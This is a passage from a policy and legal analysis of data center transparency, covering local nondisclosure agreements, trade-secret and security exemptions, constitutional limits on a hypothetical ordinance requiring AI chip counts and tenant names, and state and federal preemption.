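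In Minnesota, a bill by Maye Quade failed in 2025. A broader one, HF 4077, which would have limited local governments' use of nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), passed a House committee in March 2026. League of Minnesota Cities' *Lawmakers Consider Limits on Local Government Use of Nondisclosure Agreements* explains that amendments extended the bill to school districts, port authorities and other local bodies, but limited it to projects financed at least partly with local money or borrowing. Local governments could still have signed NDAs for data centers that took no such financing. Even so, nine Republicans on another House committee voted the bill down in April, after the state Chamber of Commerce and another business group testified.

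North Dakota's bill, SB 2406, had a much harsher penalty. A company that signed an NDA with an agency could not get a permit or zoning change from it, and could lose a permit it already had. *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed* (Beach, 2026) describes a hearing on September 1. Governor Kelly Armstrong argued that the state's records law already prevents officials from signing such NDAs. The bill's sponsor, Senator Tim Mathern, replied that breaking that law has very few consequences. He said people near Harwood had learned of an Applied Digital project only six weeks before the planned groundbreaking.

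Opponents objected that the bill would punish a company for an official's mistake and could halt a project over paperwork. The first objection isn't very convincing, since the company is often the one that insists on the NDA, as Applied Digital did in Louisiana. The second is stronger, because revoking the permit of a half-built campus would hurt workers and the town as well as the developer, so officials might never do it. A fine would be easier to impose. Noël would fine officials who sign NDAs and make them report any they have already signed.

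Armstrong supported an amendment that would have allowed NDAs for information already confidential or exempt under state law. He gave the example of the state-owned Bank of North Dakota, which sees a company's private finances when it considers a loan. Under the amendment, officials could not have promised to hide anything the records law makes public, but the law's exemptions would not have changed.

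Some governments have restricted NDAs without waiting for a state law. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, banned data center NDAs in the agencies he oversees. Big Rapids Township in Michigan bars employees and elected officials from signing NDAs on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding, according to AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*. Under Pima County's policy, NDAs expire 90 days before a public decision, so residents can use the information before the decision is made. Florida counts its 12 months from the date the company asks for secrecy, so the period may end well before the vote or after it.

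### What counts as a trade secret

Even without an NDA, officials can withhold a document that contains a trade secret. Nearly every state bases its definition on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law. The information must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily learn it by proper means, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret.

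An NDA helps a company meet the second condition but does little for the first, because marking a page "confidential" doesn't make its numbers valuable to a rival. When only part of a document qualifies, agencies must generally black out that part and release the rest. In some states, including Oregon, officials must release even a real trade secret if the public interest requires it in that particular case.

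A developer can also benefit when neighbors don't know about a project, since early opposition can stop it. The trade-secret test wasn't written to protect that benefit. A company claiming a trade secret needs to explain who would profit from the information and how.

### Google's water in The Dalles

The best-known dispute over such a claim took place in The Dalles, an Oregon city of about 15,000 people where Google has had data centers since 2006. In 2021 Google wanted to build two more. The Oregonian, the state's largest newspaper, asked the city how much water the company already used. The city refused to answer, claiming the figures were Google's trade secret.

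In Oregon, if a city refuses a records request, the requester can appeal to the county's district attorney. A city that loses the appeal must either release the records or go to court. *City sued its own newspaper to hide Google data center* (Mark, 2026) describes how The Dalles sued a newspaper that had won such an appeal. In November 2021, soon after the city sued, its council approved a $28.5 million deal in which Google would pay for improvements to the water system. Residents still couldn't see how much water Google was using when the council voted on water for the company's expansion.

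The city settled after 13 months, in December 2022, and agreed to release ten years of water-use figures. They showed that Google had used about 355 million gallons in 2021, or 29 percent of the city's water use, and that its use had nearly tripled in five years. Because the parties settled, no judge decided whether water use can be a trade secret, and other cities can still make the same claim.

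Could a competitor have profited from the number? Most of the water cools the computers by evaporating, and each liter that evaporates removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat. If all of it had evaporated, the calculation would be:

355 million gallons × 3.785 liters × 0.68 kWh ≈ 914 million kWh a year

914 million kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 104 megawatts

This is only a rough guide to the site's average power use. Some of the water goes down the drain, which makes the estimate too high, and in cold weather outside air can remove heat with little evaporation, which makes it too low. A rival could learn more from the generator sizes in an air permit. Google has since published yearly water use by location in its environmental reports, which makes it very hard to defend keeping such totals secret. Daily or hourly readings would reveal more about how the machines run, so a company would have a better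 case for withholding them.

The newspaper had free help from lawyers at a press freedom group. Residents often request records without legal help, and doing so can be risky. An Arkansas mother faced a lawsuit after obtaining public records about a planned Google data center, according to *An Arkansas Mom Obtained Public Records About a New Data Center* (Stern, 2026). Stern wants a federal law against lawsuits meant to discourage people from speaking out.

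Secrecy about data centers is still an issue in Oregon. OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek’s data center pause* (2026) reports that critics of the industry focused on the widespread use of NDAs in November 2026, as local governments in the east of the state went to court to challenge Governor Tina Kotek's pause on data centers. The same month, The Dalles opened a web page answering common questions about data centers, Avery reports in *The Dalles launches data center FAQ page*.

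### Megawatts, chips and customers

A company has a weak case for calling a site's total power capacity a trade secret once construction is under way, because outsiders can often estimate it from permits and images. The case is stronger before the project is announced, when a rival could use the number to plan its own expansion or compete for the same grid connection.

Companies might argue that an estimate from satellite images doesn't make the number "readily" available by proper means. They could cite duPont v. Christopher (1970), in which a federal appeals court held that photographing a half-built chemical plant from an airplane was an improper way to learn a secret process. The precedent probably wouldn't help them much, because that plant was exposed only until the roof went on, while a data center's cooling units stay outdoors for years and anyone can now buy pictures of them.

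The number and model of chips have the strongest claim to secrecy of the four. Together they reveal a site's computing capacity and would help a rival estimate what the owner paid and how large a model it could train there. Outsiders can't see the chips, and owners usually restrict who can. But a company that has advertised its chip count, as xAI did for its first Memphis site, can't call the same number secret. The claim also weakens with time, because a four-year-old count of chips the owner has since replaced would have little value to anyone.

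A law could require public disclosure of a rounded figure, such as capacity to the nearest 50,000 H100-equivalents, and leave the exact inventory confidential. The rounded figure would give rivals less information than the inventory would. It would also make a company less likely to claim that the government had taken its property by publishing a trade secret.

For now, the trade secret exemption rarely matters for chips, because records laws cover only documents an agency has, and permit files normally contain no chip count. Tax appraisers come closest to having one, since Haskell County's appraiser must value servers every year. The property lists that companies file with appraisers may name the chips, but Texas makes those lists confidential, so residents can't get them through a records request.

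Customer names are harder to classify. Courts have long protected customer lists, which a competitor could use to poach business. A single tenant's name is less useful, especially when the tenant's staff work in the building and its logo may soon be displayed outside. The name can be valuable to landowners before the developer has bought the land, because they would raise their prices, and to rival developers during lease negotiations. After the tenant has moved in, the name mainly reveals to competitors where the tenant's computers are, which the industry usually knows already for large sites.

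A cloud customer's name is easier to protect, because the customer may have no visible connection to the building. Publishing it could reveal that an AI company has switched suppliers or is about to expand. Local officials seldom have the name anyway.

### Security exemptions

Public records laws also protect details that would help someone attack critical infrastructure, such as power plants and water systems. The wording varies, but Texas, for example, makes documents confidential if they identify the technical details of particular vulnerabilities to terrorism. Under a rule like that, an agency has to point to a vulnerability that the document would expose, not just call a data center "critical".

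A data center's yearly water total or capacity in megawatts almost never helps an attacker, who gains little from learning that a building visible from the highway uses 100 megawatts instead of 80. Electrical diagrams are more sensitive because they can show which single cable or switch would shut the site down. Camera positions, guard schedules, fuel lines and fiber-optic cable routes are also sensitive. An agency can withhold these details and still release the totals that appear in the same document.

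Chip counts are somewhat sensitive, depending on how detailed they are. AI accelerators are valuable and small enough to steal, so a precise inventory by room would help a thief. A total for the campus would add little, because anyone can already see that a large AI data center is full of expensive chips. Delivery dates are more sensitive than either kind of count, at least until the chips have been delivered.

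Disclosing a tenant's name normally raises no security problem, but a military or intelligence agency might have good reason to hide which building holds its computers. The Armory agreement in St. Louis has a national security exception that allows for this. If the developer can decide when the exception applies, it could use it to hide an ordinary commercial tenant. A better rule would make the developer privately show a city lawyer or a judge the federal contract or order that requires the secrecy.

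## Would a rule to disclose chips survive a constitutional challenge?

Agencies normally hold no chip counts, so a city that wanted one would have to order companies to provide it. The companies could then challenge the order under the US Constitution. Their chances would depend on its wording, so this section considers the hypothetical ordinance below. No city is known to have adopted anything like it.

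Every data center above 10 megawatts must:

- file with the city each quarter, for publication, the number of its AI accelerators by model;
- name, in the same public filing, each tenant that uses more than a tenth of them;
- admit city inspectors who come to check the filing.

Suppose that state law lets the city pass this ordinance, which is doubtful in many states, and that no higher law overrides it.

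No lawsuit from 2025 or 2026 appears to challenge a data center disclosure rule. Developers have sued over moratoriums instead. One is seeking $100 million over a freeze in Hill County, Texas, according to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026). Another is suing Chatham County, North Carolina, for blocking a 750-megawatt project, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). Disclosure rules may have given companies little to sue over so far. California's AB 1577 dates only from September, makes only totals public and doesn't require companies to report their chips. Lawyers expect challenges to state data center laws, and Mondaq's *State Regulation of Data Centers* lists possible claims under the First Amendment, the Takings Clause and the Contracts Clause. For now, the closest precedents concern drug prices, greenhouse gases, hotel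 registers and pesticides.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts judge many compelled statements under strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it, and few rules pass. Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection. Under the intermediate test from Central Hudson (1980), a rule must directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary.

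The most lenient test comes from Zauderer (1985), a case about an Ohio lawyer whose ad said that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they could still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in such an ad if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

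A company might argue that a chip count, though factual, is controversial because so many towns are fighting over data centers. In NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law that required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Court refused to apply Zauderer because the notice advertised the state's services, not the clinics' own, and because abortion was a controversial topic. A chip count, by contrast, describes the company's own equipment, and people who disagree about data centers can still agree on the number.

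X Corp. v. Bonta (2024) would give the company little more help, because listing Nvidia chips by model doesn't require it to take a position on a political question. In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, applied strict scrutiny to a law that made social media platforms report whether and how they defined hate speech, disinformation and similar categories, which forced them to take positions on political questions.

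The latest ruling on California's climate disclosure laws is better for the city. On November 9, 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel considered SB 253, which requires companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue to report emissions from their own operations (Scope 1) and from the energy they buy (Scope 2). The law would also require them to report emissions from suppliers, customers and others in their value chain (Scope 3). WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the panel treated Scope 1 and 2 reporting as commercial speech and let California enforce those requirements, but held that the Scope 3 requirement is probably unconstitutional. A second law, SB 261, which required companies to assess their climate-related financial risks, also failed. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures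 in Place* (2026) describes the difference as one between reporting past emissions and making contested predictions. By that distinction, a chip count is close to Scope 1 reporting, and it is easier to measure.

The city would have more trouble explaining why it needs the number. In the climate case, California wanted to inform investors and reduce emissions, and the panel credited studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. A year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had upheld an Oregon law that makes drug manufacturers report prices, costs and profits. Oregon wanted to give drug buyers, including itself, a stronger negotiating position. The court noted in that case that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial interest (opinion reprinted in the appeal by the industry's trade association, PhRMA 2026).

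A city's natural interests are heat, electrical load and fire risk. The company could fairly ask why it must count chips for those purposes when a figure in megawatts would do. The city might reply that a meter shows only past use, while the installed chips show how much power the site could draw. However, the equipment's electrical capacity also shows this.

This mismatch might even raise the level of scrutiny. The climate and drug rulings classed the reports as commercial speech because they informed people who were investing or buying. A city that defends its chip-count rule purely as a safety measure can't rely on that reasoning. It could add that investors and cloud customers would use the count, but a court may doubt that informing them is a city's job. Under one reading of X Corp., any compelled report that isn't commercial speech faces strict scrutiny, however routine its contents.

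Judge Lucy Koh, who wrote the Oregon opinion, thought that reading would endanger even the tax form on which charities report their finances. She preferred to reserve strict scrutiny for reporting rules that require a political or ideological statement, as two other appeals courts have done. In 2011, one of those courts upheld a rule that makes investment managers report their holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter, by name, number of shares and value. A quarterly list of chips by model and number is not very different, although the court ruled only on reporting to the agency, not on publication. Koh didn't settle the question, because Oregon's law passed intermediate scrutiny anyway.

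Two other points in the Oregon case favor the city. The dissenting judge objected to making companies explain their prices, but accepted that Oregon could probably demand plain figures such as prices and sales revenue. And the majority considered it less intrusive for the government to publish a report, as the city would under the hypothetical ordinance, than to make the company deliver the message itself.

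A requirement to disclose tenants' names is harder to defend than one to disclose chips. A company would compare it to Scope 3 emissions reporting, since it concerns what somebody else does with the hardware. The city could answer that an operator knows its tenants from its leases, whereas companies would have to collect Scope 3 figures from others or estimate them. It could also cite a 1995 Eighth Circuit ruling that allowed the federal government to make a lawyer report the names of clients behind large cash payments.

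But the ordinance requires the operator to disclose who *uses* the chips. If a tenant resells computing to cloud customers, the operator may not know who those customers are or how much they use. The city could remove most of that problem by requiring the operator to name only those who *lease* more than a tenth of the chips directly from it. The ordinance should also state that if a court strikes down one clause, the others remain in force. California may lose the rest of SB 253 if the trial court finds that legislators wouldn't have wanted it without Scope 3.

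The law could change soon. Because the climate panel was split, WilmerHale expected a request for a rehearing, which was due around November 23. In the Oregon case, PhRMA (2026) has asked the Supreme Court whether a state can justify a reporting rule merely by pointing to "information asymmetries" about a product. In June the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case (Moreno 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). xAI (2026), the AI company behind the Colossus sites in Memphis, filed a brief supporting the drug makers. It argues that compelled speech should typically trigger strict scrutiny and that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no limiting principle. If the Supreme Court agreed, a rule requiring companies to publish chip counts would be very hard to defend anywhere in the country.

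### Inspectors at the door

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. Since 1967, if an owner refuses entry, a city inspector has generally needed a warrant to enter parts of a building that aren't open to the public. The warrant isn't hard to get, because the city only has to show that it is following a reasonable inspection program, not that it suspects a violation.

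Business records have similar protection. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. A hotel owner who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine, with no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. The Court held, 5 to 4, that the owner must have that chance, called precompliance review.

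The hypothetical ordinance has the same defect. It says that companies must admit inspectors and offers no way to object beforehand.

To save the clause as written, the city would have to show that data centers are a "closely regulated" industry. Inspectors may enter such businesses without a warrant if the inspections serve a substantial interest, have to be unannounced to work, and follow rules that limit the inspectors' discretion. The city could point to diesel tanks, high-voltage equipment and air permits. But the Court in Patel counted only four industries in this category: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It refused to add hotels, despite their licenses and sanitary rules, because nothing inherent in running one poses a clear and significant danger to the public. Counting servers has less to do with danger than inspecting a mine does, so the city would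 probably lose.

The ordinance could easily fix this by requiring written notice, letting the operator take an objection to a hearing officer or judge before any penalty, and providing for a warrant if the operator still refuses entry. The inspection clause would then probably survive. The delay would do little harm, because an operator can't easily remove tens of thousands of accelerators in a week and put them back afterward.

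At a site with several tenants, a tenant that rents a locked cage has its own privacy rights there, and the landlord usually can't waive them. The rule therefore also needs to require inspectors to get the tenant's consent or a warrant that covers the cage.

The filing itself could also count as a search. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City ordinance that made Airbnb and its competitors hand over data on every host each month, including names and addresses. The judge relied heavily on Patel, and the city later adopted a narrower rule. Older Supreme Court decisions, however, give agencies wide latitude to demand reports. In United States v. Morton Salt (1950), the Court required only that a demand be within the agency's authority, reasonably definite and relevant to its purpose.

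The chip clause looks more like the order in Morton Salt, since it requires only a few totals. The tenant clause looks slightly more like the Airbnb rule, because it requires customers' names, but a large data center has far fewer tenants to report than Airbnb has hosts. Letting the company contest a filing demand before it owes a fine would protect both clauses.

### Publishing a trade secret

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A trade secret can be property, and publishing it can destroy its value. An exact, current chip count by model may well qualify as a trade secret.

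In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), a pesticide maker objected when the Environmental Protection Agency planned to disclose data that it had submitted to get its products registered. The Supreme Court divided the data by date:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1972 amendments | Nothing about secrecy | No |
| Between the 1972 and 1978 amendments | Secrecy for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
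| After the 1978 amendments | Disclosure of health, safety and environmental data | No |

The test was whether the company reasonably expected secrecy when it handed over the data. The city has a good case under that test for chips that a company installs after the ordinance takes effect, because the company knows the terms. Its case is weaker for chips already installed, and weaker still if officials signed an NDA. An NDA that covers equipment could give the company the same expectation of secrecy that Monsanto had between 1972 and 1978, unless the agreement allows disclosures that the law requires.

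The company's best precedent is Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002). Massachusetts had ordered tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand by relative amount, and it could publish the lists if doing so might benefit public health. The First Circuit, which covers most of New England, held that this would be a taking, though its judges gave different reasons. Massachusetts lost even though its purpose was much more urgent than a city's would be in counting chips.

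In the Oregon drug case, the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result and rejected the takings claim. It weighed three factors from Penn Central (1978): the owner's reasonable expectations, the economic effect and the character of the government's action. It found that drug makers have long worked under heavy regulation, that Oregon had allowed disclosure of trade secrets in the public interest since 1987, and that publishing part of a secret might leave much of its value intact. PhRMA's claim was also harder to win because it challenged the provision in all its applications, before Oregon had published any trade secrets.

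A data center company could argue that nearly all of this differs from its own case. Its industry has no comparable history of disclosure, and the hypothetical ordinance makes every count public without requiring anyone to weigh the public interest first. The company could also cite a footnote in Nollan v. California Coastal Commission (1987), where the Supreme Court said that the right to build on one's own land isn't a "governmental benefit" like a pesticide registration. If that reasoning applies, a city can't defend the disclosure as a condition of receiving a government benefit.

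xAI sued California's attorney general over AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". A federal judge refused to block it and found xAI's takings claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. The case is on appeal at the Ninth Circuit. A company fighting the chip ordinance would have a more concrete claim, because it could show a judge the exact figure it had to disclose and name the competitors who wanted it.

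Courts normally remedy a taking by awarding money and leaving the law in force, although the tobacco companies got the Massachusetts law blocked. The amount would be hard to predict. A company would have to prove how much it lost because rivals learned that it had exactly 50,000 chips of one model rather than roughly that many, and the loss might be small. Even so, a small city might drop the ordinance rather than risk having to pay.

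### Conditions on a permit

A company might prefer a different property argument, based on four Supreme Court cases about permit conditions. In Nollan, California would let a couple rebuild a beach house only if they gave the public a right of way across their land. The Court required an "essential nexus" between such a condition and the harm the project would cause. Dolan v. City of Tigard (1994) added that the condition must be roughly proportional to the harm. Koontz (2013) extended both tests to demands for money and to permits that officials refuse because the owner won't accept a condition. In Sheetz v. County of El Dorado (2024), which concerned a $23,420 traffic fee, the Court held that a condition isn't exempt from these tests just because legislators imposed it.

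Lawyers call such a condition an exaction. The hypothetical ordinance isn't one, since it applies to every large data center, including those that don't need a permit. If the city moved the same duties into a conditional use permit, a court would first have to decide whether a demand for information counts as an exaction, because the tests apply only when the government asks for something it would have to pay for if it took it outright.

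The city would argue that cities request information in every permit application, from soil studies to traffic counts, and that courts would face endless cases if each question needed its own nexus. The company would answer that trade secrets are property under Monsanto, so a city that demands one for publication is demanding property, just as if it had demanded a strip of land. Both arguments are sound within limits. Ordinary questions about a project are probably not exactions, but a demand to publish a valuable secret might be.

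If the tests did apply, the condition would have to be connected to local harm. A chip count has some connection to heat and electrical load, but tenants' names have almost none. Proportionality would depend on whether the information was published, because filling in the form takes little work but losing a secret might cost a company a lot.

Inspections raise a related problem because inspectors enter the property. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), the Supreme Court held that California committed a taking by giving union organizers a right to enter farms. The Court added that reasonable health and safety inspections required as a condition of a permit should easily satisfy the nexus and proportionality tests. The city would therefore do better to describe the visits as checks on electrical load and cooling that include a chip count than as a census of AI hardware.

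### One rule in each county

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this power a limit on state and local laws, known as the dormant commerce clause, which mainly bars discrimination against out-of-state business. Under Pike v. Bruce Church (1970), courts can also strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state business alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

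National Pork Producers v. Ross (2023) made such challenges harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of closely confined sows, though nearly all of its pork came from other states. The producers argued that a state may not in effect control how farmers work elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected any such general rule and let the ban stand, although the justices disagreed about how to apply Pike.

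The chip ordinance has a much narrower reach than the pork law. It covers equipment inside the city, whoever owns it, and doesn't change how anyone builds or uses a data center elsewhere. Although the climate disclosure laws apply to large companies based in other states, a trial court dismissed the claim that they regulated conduct outside California, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins California Corporate Climate Risk Disclosure Law*.

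A company would have a stronger argument about the combined burden of many local rules. If 30 counties copied the ordinance, an operator with one campus in each would owe 120 filings a year. One county might count chips in storage, another might count only those switched on, and a third might define a tenant to include cloud customers. The company could cite Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines (1959), in which the Court struck down an Illinois rule on truck mudguards because a type that Illinois required was illegal in Arkansas. But a data center, unlike a truck, doesn't cross state lines, so its operator can follow a different form at each site. The operator also presumably keeps an inventory of its chips already, since they are so expensive.

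The company would therefore probably lose this argument, unless the ordinance singled out businesses from other states. PhRMA also brought a commerce clause claim against Oregon's drug law, and the trial judge would not rule for either side without more facts, so a detailed record of compliance costs could still matter. A single state form with shared definitions would remove most of the burden.

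### Redrafting the ordinance

Confidential filing is the obvious answer to the takings problem, because a chip count that competitors never see keeps its value as a secret and the company has little to be compensated for. Confidentiality helps less with the speech problem. The Ninth Circuit held in another 2024 case that even a confidential report can amount to compelled speech, and the Oregon panel saw no authority for giving confidentiality any role in First Amendment analysis. Confidentiality may also undercut the city's reasons for the rule if the purpose is to inform investors, who couldn't see the results, though it wouldn't hinder a rule meant to help the fire department.

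A compromise is to publish by default and let companies mark trade secrets, as Oregon does with drug reports. By May 2020 manufacturers had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports, and by the end of 2023 the number of claims had passed 10,500, by the industry's count. The state had not published any of the information the claims covered. A city with no specialist staff would probably do no better unless it required each claim to have a reason and an expiration date.

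A disclosure rule would be easier to defend and enforce if it covered the electrical capacity of the computing equipment, in megawatts, instead of chip counts. Capacity relates to the city's interests in heat and load, which makes the speech argument easier. Inspectors could check much of it from electrical equipment without entering a tenant's cage. The figure is also unlikely to qualify as a trade secret. A court may soon consider that question in Wisconsin, where an environmental law firm has sued the Public Service Commission to obtain the expected power demand of a Meta data center in Beaver Dam. Legal Reader quotes one of the firm's lawyers as saying that the commission had released basically the same information from a different utility.

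The city would lose the chip model and much of what it could learn about computing capacity. It could recover some of that information by publishing a rounded figure for computing capacity once a year, after a delay of several months, but the company would then have a somewhat stronger takings claim than if the city published only megawatts.

A rule with a good chance of surviving would publish the computing equipment's capacity in megawatts and collect chip counts by model in confidence, to check heat and load. It would publicly name only direct tenants, after they have moved in, and let companies object before any fine or inspection. The tenant clause would still be the most likely to be struck down, because its only obvious safety purpose is to tell the city whom to call in an emergency, which doesn't require publishing a name.

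## Can state or federal government override local rules?

State or federal law could override a local disclosure ordinance even if the ordinance survived every constitutional challenge. A state legislature can take back powers it gave to cities and counties, and a valid federal law prevails over state and local law. Lawyers call this preemption, and it takes three forms.

### Express, conflict and field preemption

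Express preemption means the text of a state or federal law forbids the local rule. West Virginia's legislature passed the clearest example for data centers in 2025. The statute, *Authority to assist certified microgrid district projects*, bars counties and municipalities from enforcing local laws "concerning the creation or regulation" of a large data center that the state has certified.

Under conflict preemption, a state or federal law overrides a local rule when nobody could obey both, or when the local rule would defeat the higher law's purpose. For example, California's AB 1577 limits what cities may release from data centers' energy filings, so a city ordinance requiring staff to publish the filings in full would conflict with it.

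Under field preemption, a higher government takes over a whole subject, so local governments can't add even harmless rules. Courts usually have to infer this from how thorough the higher law is, but West Virginia's legislators wrote that they intend to "occupy the whole field" of regulating certified data centers. If a county there asked a certified site only for its yearly water use, it could argue that asking doesn't restrict anyone, but the field clause would make that argument very hard to win.

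A county can also lose in court because it never had the power to adopt a rule. A developer made that argument when it sued Hill County, Texas, for $100 million over the county's moratorium. The commissioners rescinded the moratorium two weeks after adopting it and replaced it with a development checklist, and the developer dropped the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.

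### What West Virginia took away

The West Virginia Data Economy Office's *High Impact Data Center Program* (2025) summarizes the state's law, which covers data centers that begin service on or after July 1, 2025 and have at least 90 megawatts of "critical IT load", enough for about 43,000 of the newer chips in the earlier comparison. A company must notify the state within 30 days of realizing that its project qualifies. The state then certifies the project within 14 days.

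A certified data center needs no local zoning approval, building permit, inspection or license. It must still follow the State Building Code, but no local inspector checks the work. The county therefore loses the application checklist, the site plan, the hearing and the building records.

In return, the state has to find out whether the site's IT power reaches 90 megawatts, which local ordinances rarely require companies to report. Residents may never see the figure, because the program exempts any information that a data center identifies as confidential business information from the state's public records law. As worded, the exemption applies whenever the company claims it, and nobody has to check whether the figure would help a competitor.

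A few sources of information remain. The owner still pays local property tax, so someone has to value the equipment. Utilities must file their contracts with the developer with the state's Public Service Commission, and the law doesn't waive the requirement for a state air permit.

The law matters most in places like Tucker County, where a Virginia firm has proposed a data center called Ridgeline near the small towns of Thomas and Davis. Conservation West Virginia, which opposes the law, says the project could cover 10,000 acres and include a 1,000-megawatt power plant. If the state certifies it, neither the towns nor the county can require the developer to answer questions as a condition of approval. Jefferson County, West Virginia (2025), considered its own data center rule and quoted the state prohibition in its planning papers. Such a rule could still apply to data centers too small for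 state certification.

In *Moratorium Nation*, Bommarito (2026) surveyed all 50 states and found that only West Virginia had preemption aimed at a specific sector. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* also says there are few such laws, though it mentions a milder bill in New Hampshire.

### Partial limits, and laws that protect local power

Some states keep local approval but narrow it. According to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*, they require municipalities to process applications faster and restrict the grounds for refusing a permit. This resembles by-right approval and leaves municipalities little room to ask questions unrelated to those grounds.

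Other states give the decision to a special body, as Utah does with its Military Installation Development Authority. In Ohio, a state siting board approves large power plants, and its approval replaces local permits. In 2025 it approved a 200-megawatt gas plant to serve a Meta data center in New Albany. A state board isn't necessarily more secretive, since it may have engineers and a public docket that a rural county lacks. But county residents can't add questions to the board's form.

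Courts in Virginia and Pennsylvania have ruled out local moratoriums altogether. These rulings indirectly hurt transparency, because a moratorium gives a county time to write disclosure rules before the next application arrives. They can also lead a county to make a more lasting change. Bommarito reports that Loudoun County, Virginia, ended by-right approval after concluding it couldn't freeze applications.

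States can override counties that want data centers as well as counties that oppose them. In July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, began a one-year pause on discretionary state environmental permits for new data centers expected to draw more than 50 megawatts. During the pause, a state agency is to study their effects on energy, water and air. Local governments in eastern Oregon have gone to court to challenge a similar pause by their governor.

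Florida's SB 484, by contrast, confirms that cities and counties keep their planning and land development powers over large data centers, in addition to setting secrecy terms. Local officials had reason to want this in writing, because a 2025 storm recovery law had barred them from making many land-use rules more restrictive until October 2027. The confirmation makes it harder for a developer to argue that the state has already settled the matter, though it doesn't create a power to ask about chips.

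Politics now favors laws like Florida's more than laws like West Virginia's. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that about 11 percent of data center bills in the 2026 sessions offered new or larger incentives, compared with about 32 percent in an earlier set. Legislators who have stopped trying to attract the industry have less reason to override counties for it.

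### The two federal orders

President Trump signed an order in July 2025 that speeds up federal reviews of AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new load, along with their power equipment. The order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), doesn't mention local zoning.

The order would affect local transparency through the documents that federal law requires. It directs the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up permitting on private and federal land by changing its rules under the Clean Air Act and other statutes. Air permits are the most useful public source on a site's power, so simpler permits could give outsiders less information. The order also presumes that federal funding below half of a project's cost doesn't trigger federal environmental review. But it lets officials list projects and their review schedules on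 a public federal dashboard.

The second order, from December 2025, tells the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatens states that have "onerous" AI laws with the loss of some broadband money. It also tells the White House's advisers to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI laws. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) says that draft must not propose to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms".

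This exemption limits only what the advisers may propose to Congress. The task force could still sue over a chip-disclosure law, and the Commerce Department could still put the law on its list of onerous ones. The order directs the department to look for laws that may force AI developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The phrase about permitting reforms also allows a federal proposal that overrides local procedure, such as a deadline for deciding on any large industrial project.

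An executive order can't preempt state law by itself, because preemption must come from the Constitution, a statute, or a regulation that a statute authorizes. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, has made this argument against each of the administration's moves.

### Congress, agencies and courts in 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law preempting state AI rules. At least two attempts had failed before the December order, according to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*.

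The White House tried again in March 2026 with recommendations to Congress. Its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would bar states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but would leave in place state zoning laws and state authority "to determine the placement of AI infrastructure". Lawfare, a legal publication, called this arguably the framework's most notable exception.

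In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the bill would leave in place both generally applicable laws and rules for those who deploy or use AI. In November, Trahan called for a federal minimum that would let states keep stronger protections. The bill's prospects now depend partly on the new Democratic majority in the House.

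In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law implicitly preempts state AI laws that conflict with it. The statement concerns laws like Colorado's AI Act, not laws about buildings. No court has tested the theory on that act. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over the act, but Colorado replaced it in May before any judge ruled on their suits.

### Is a chip count about land or about AI?

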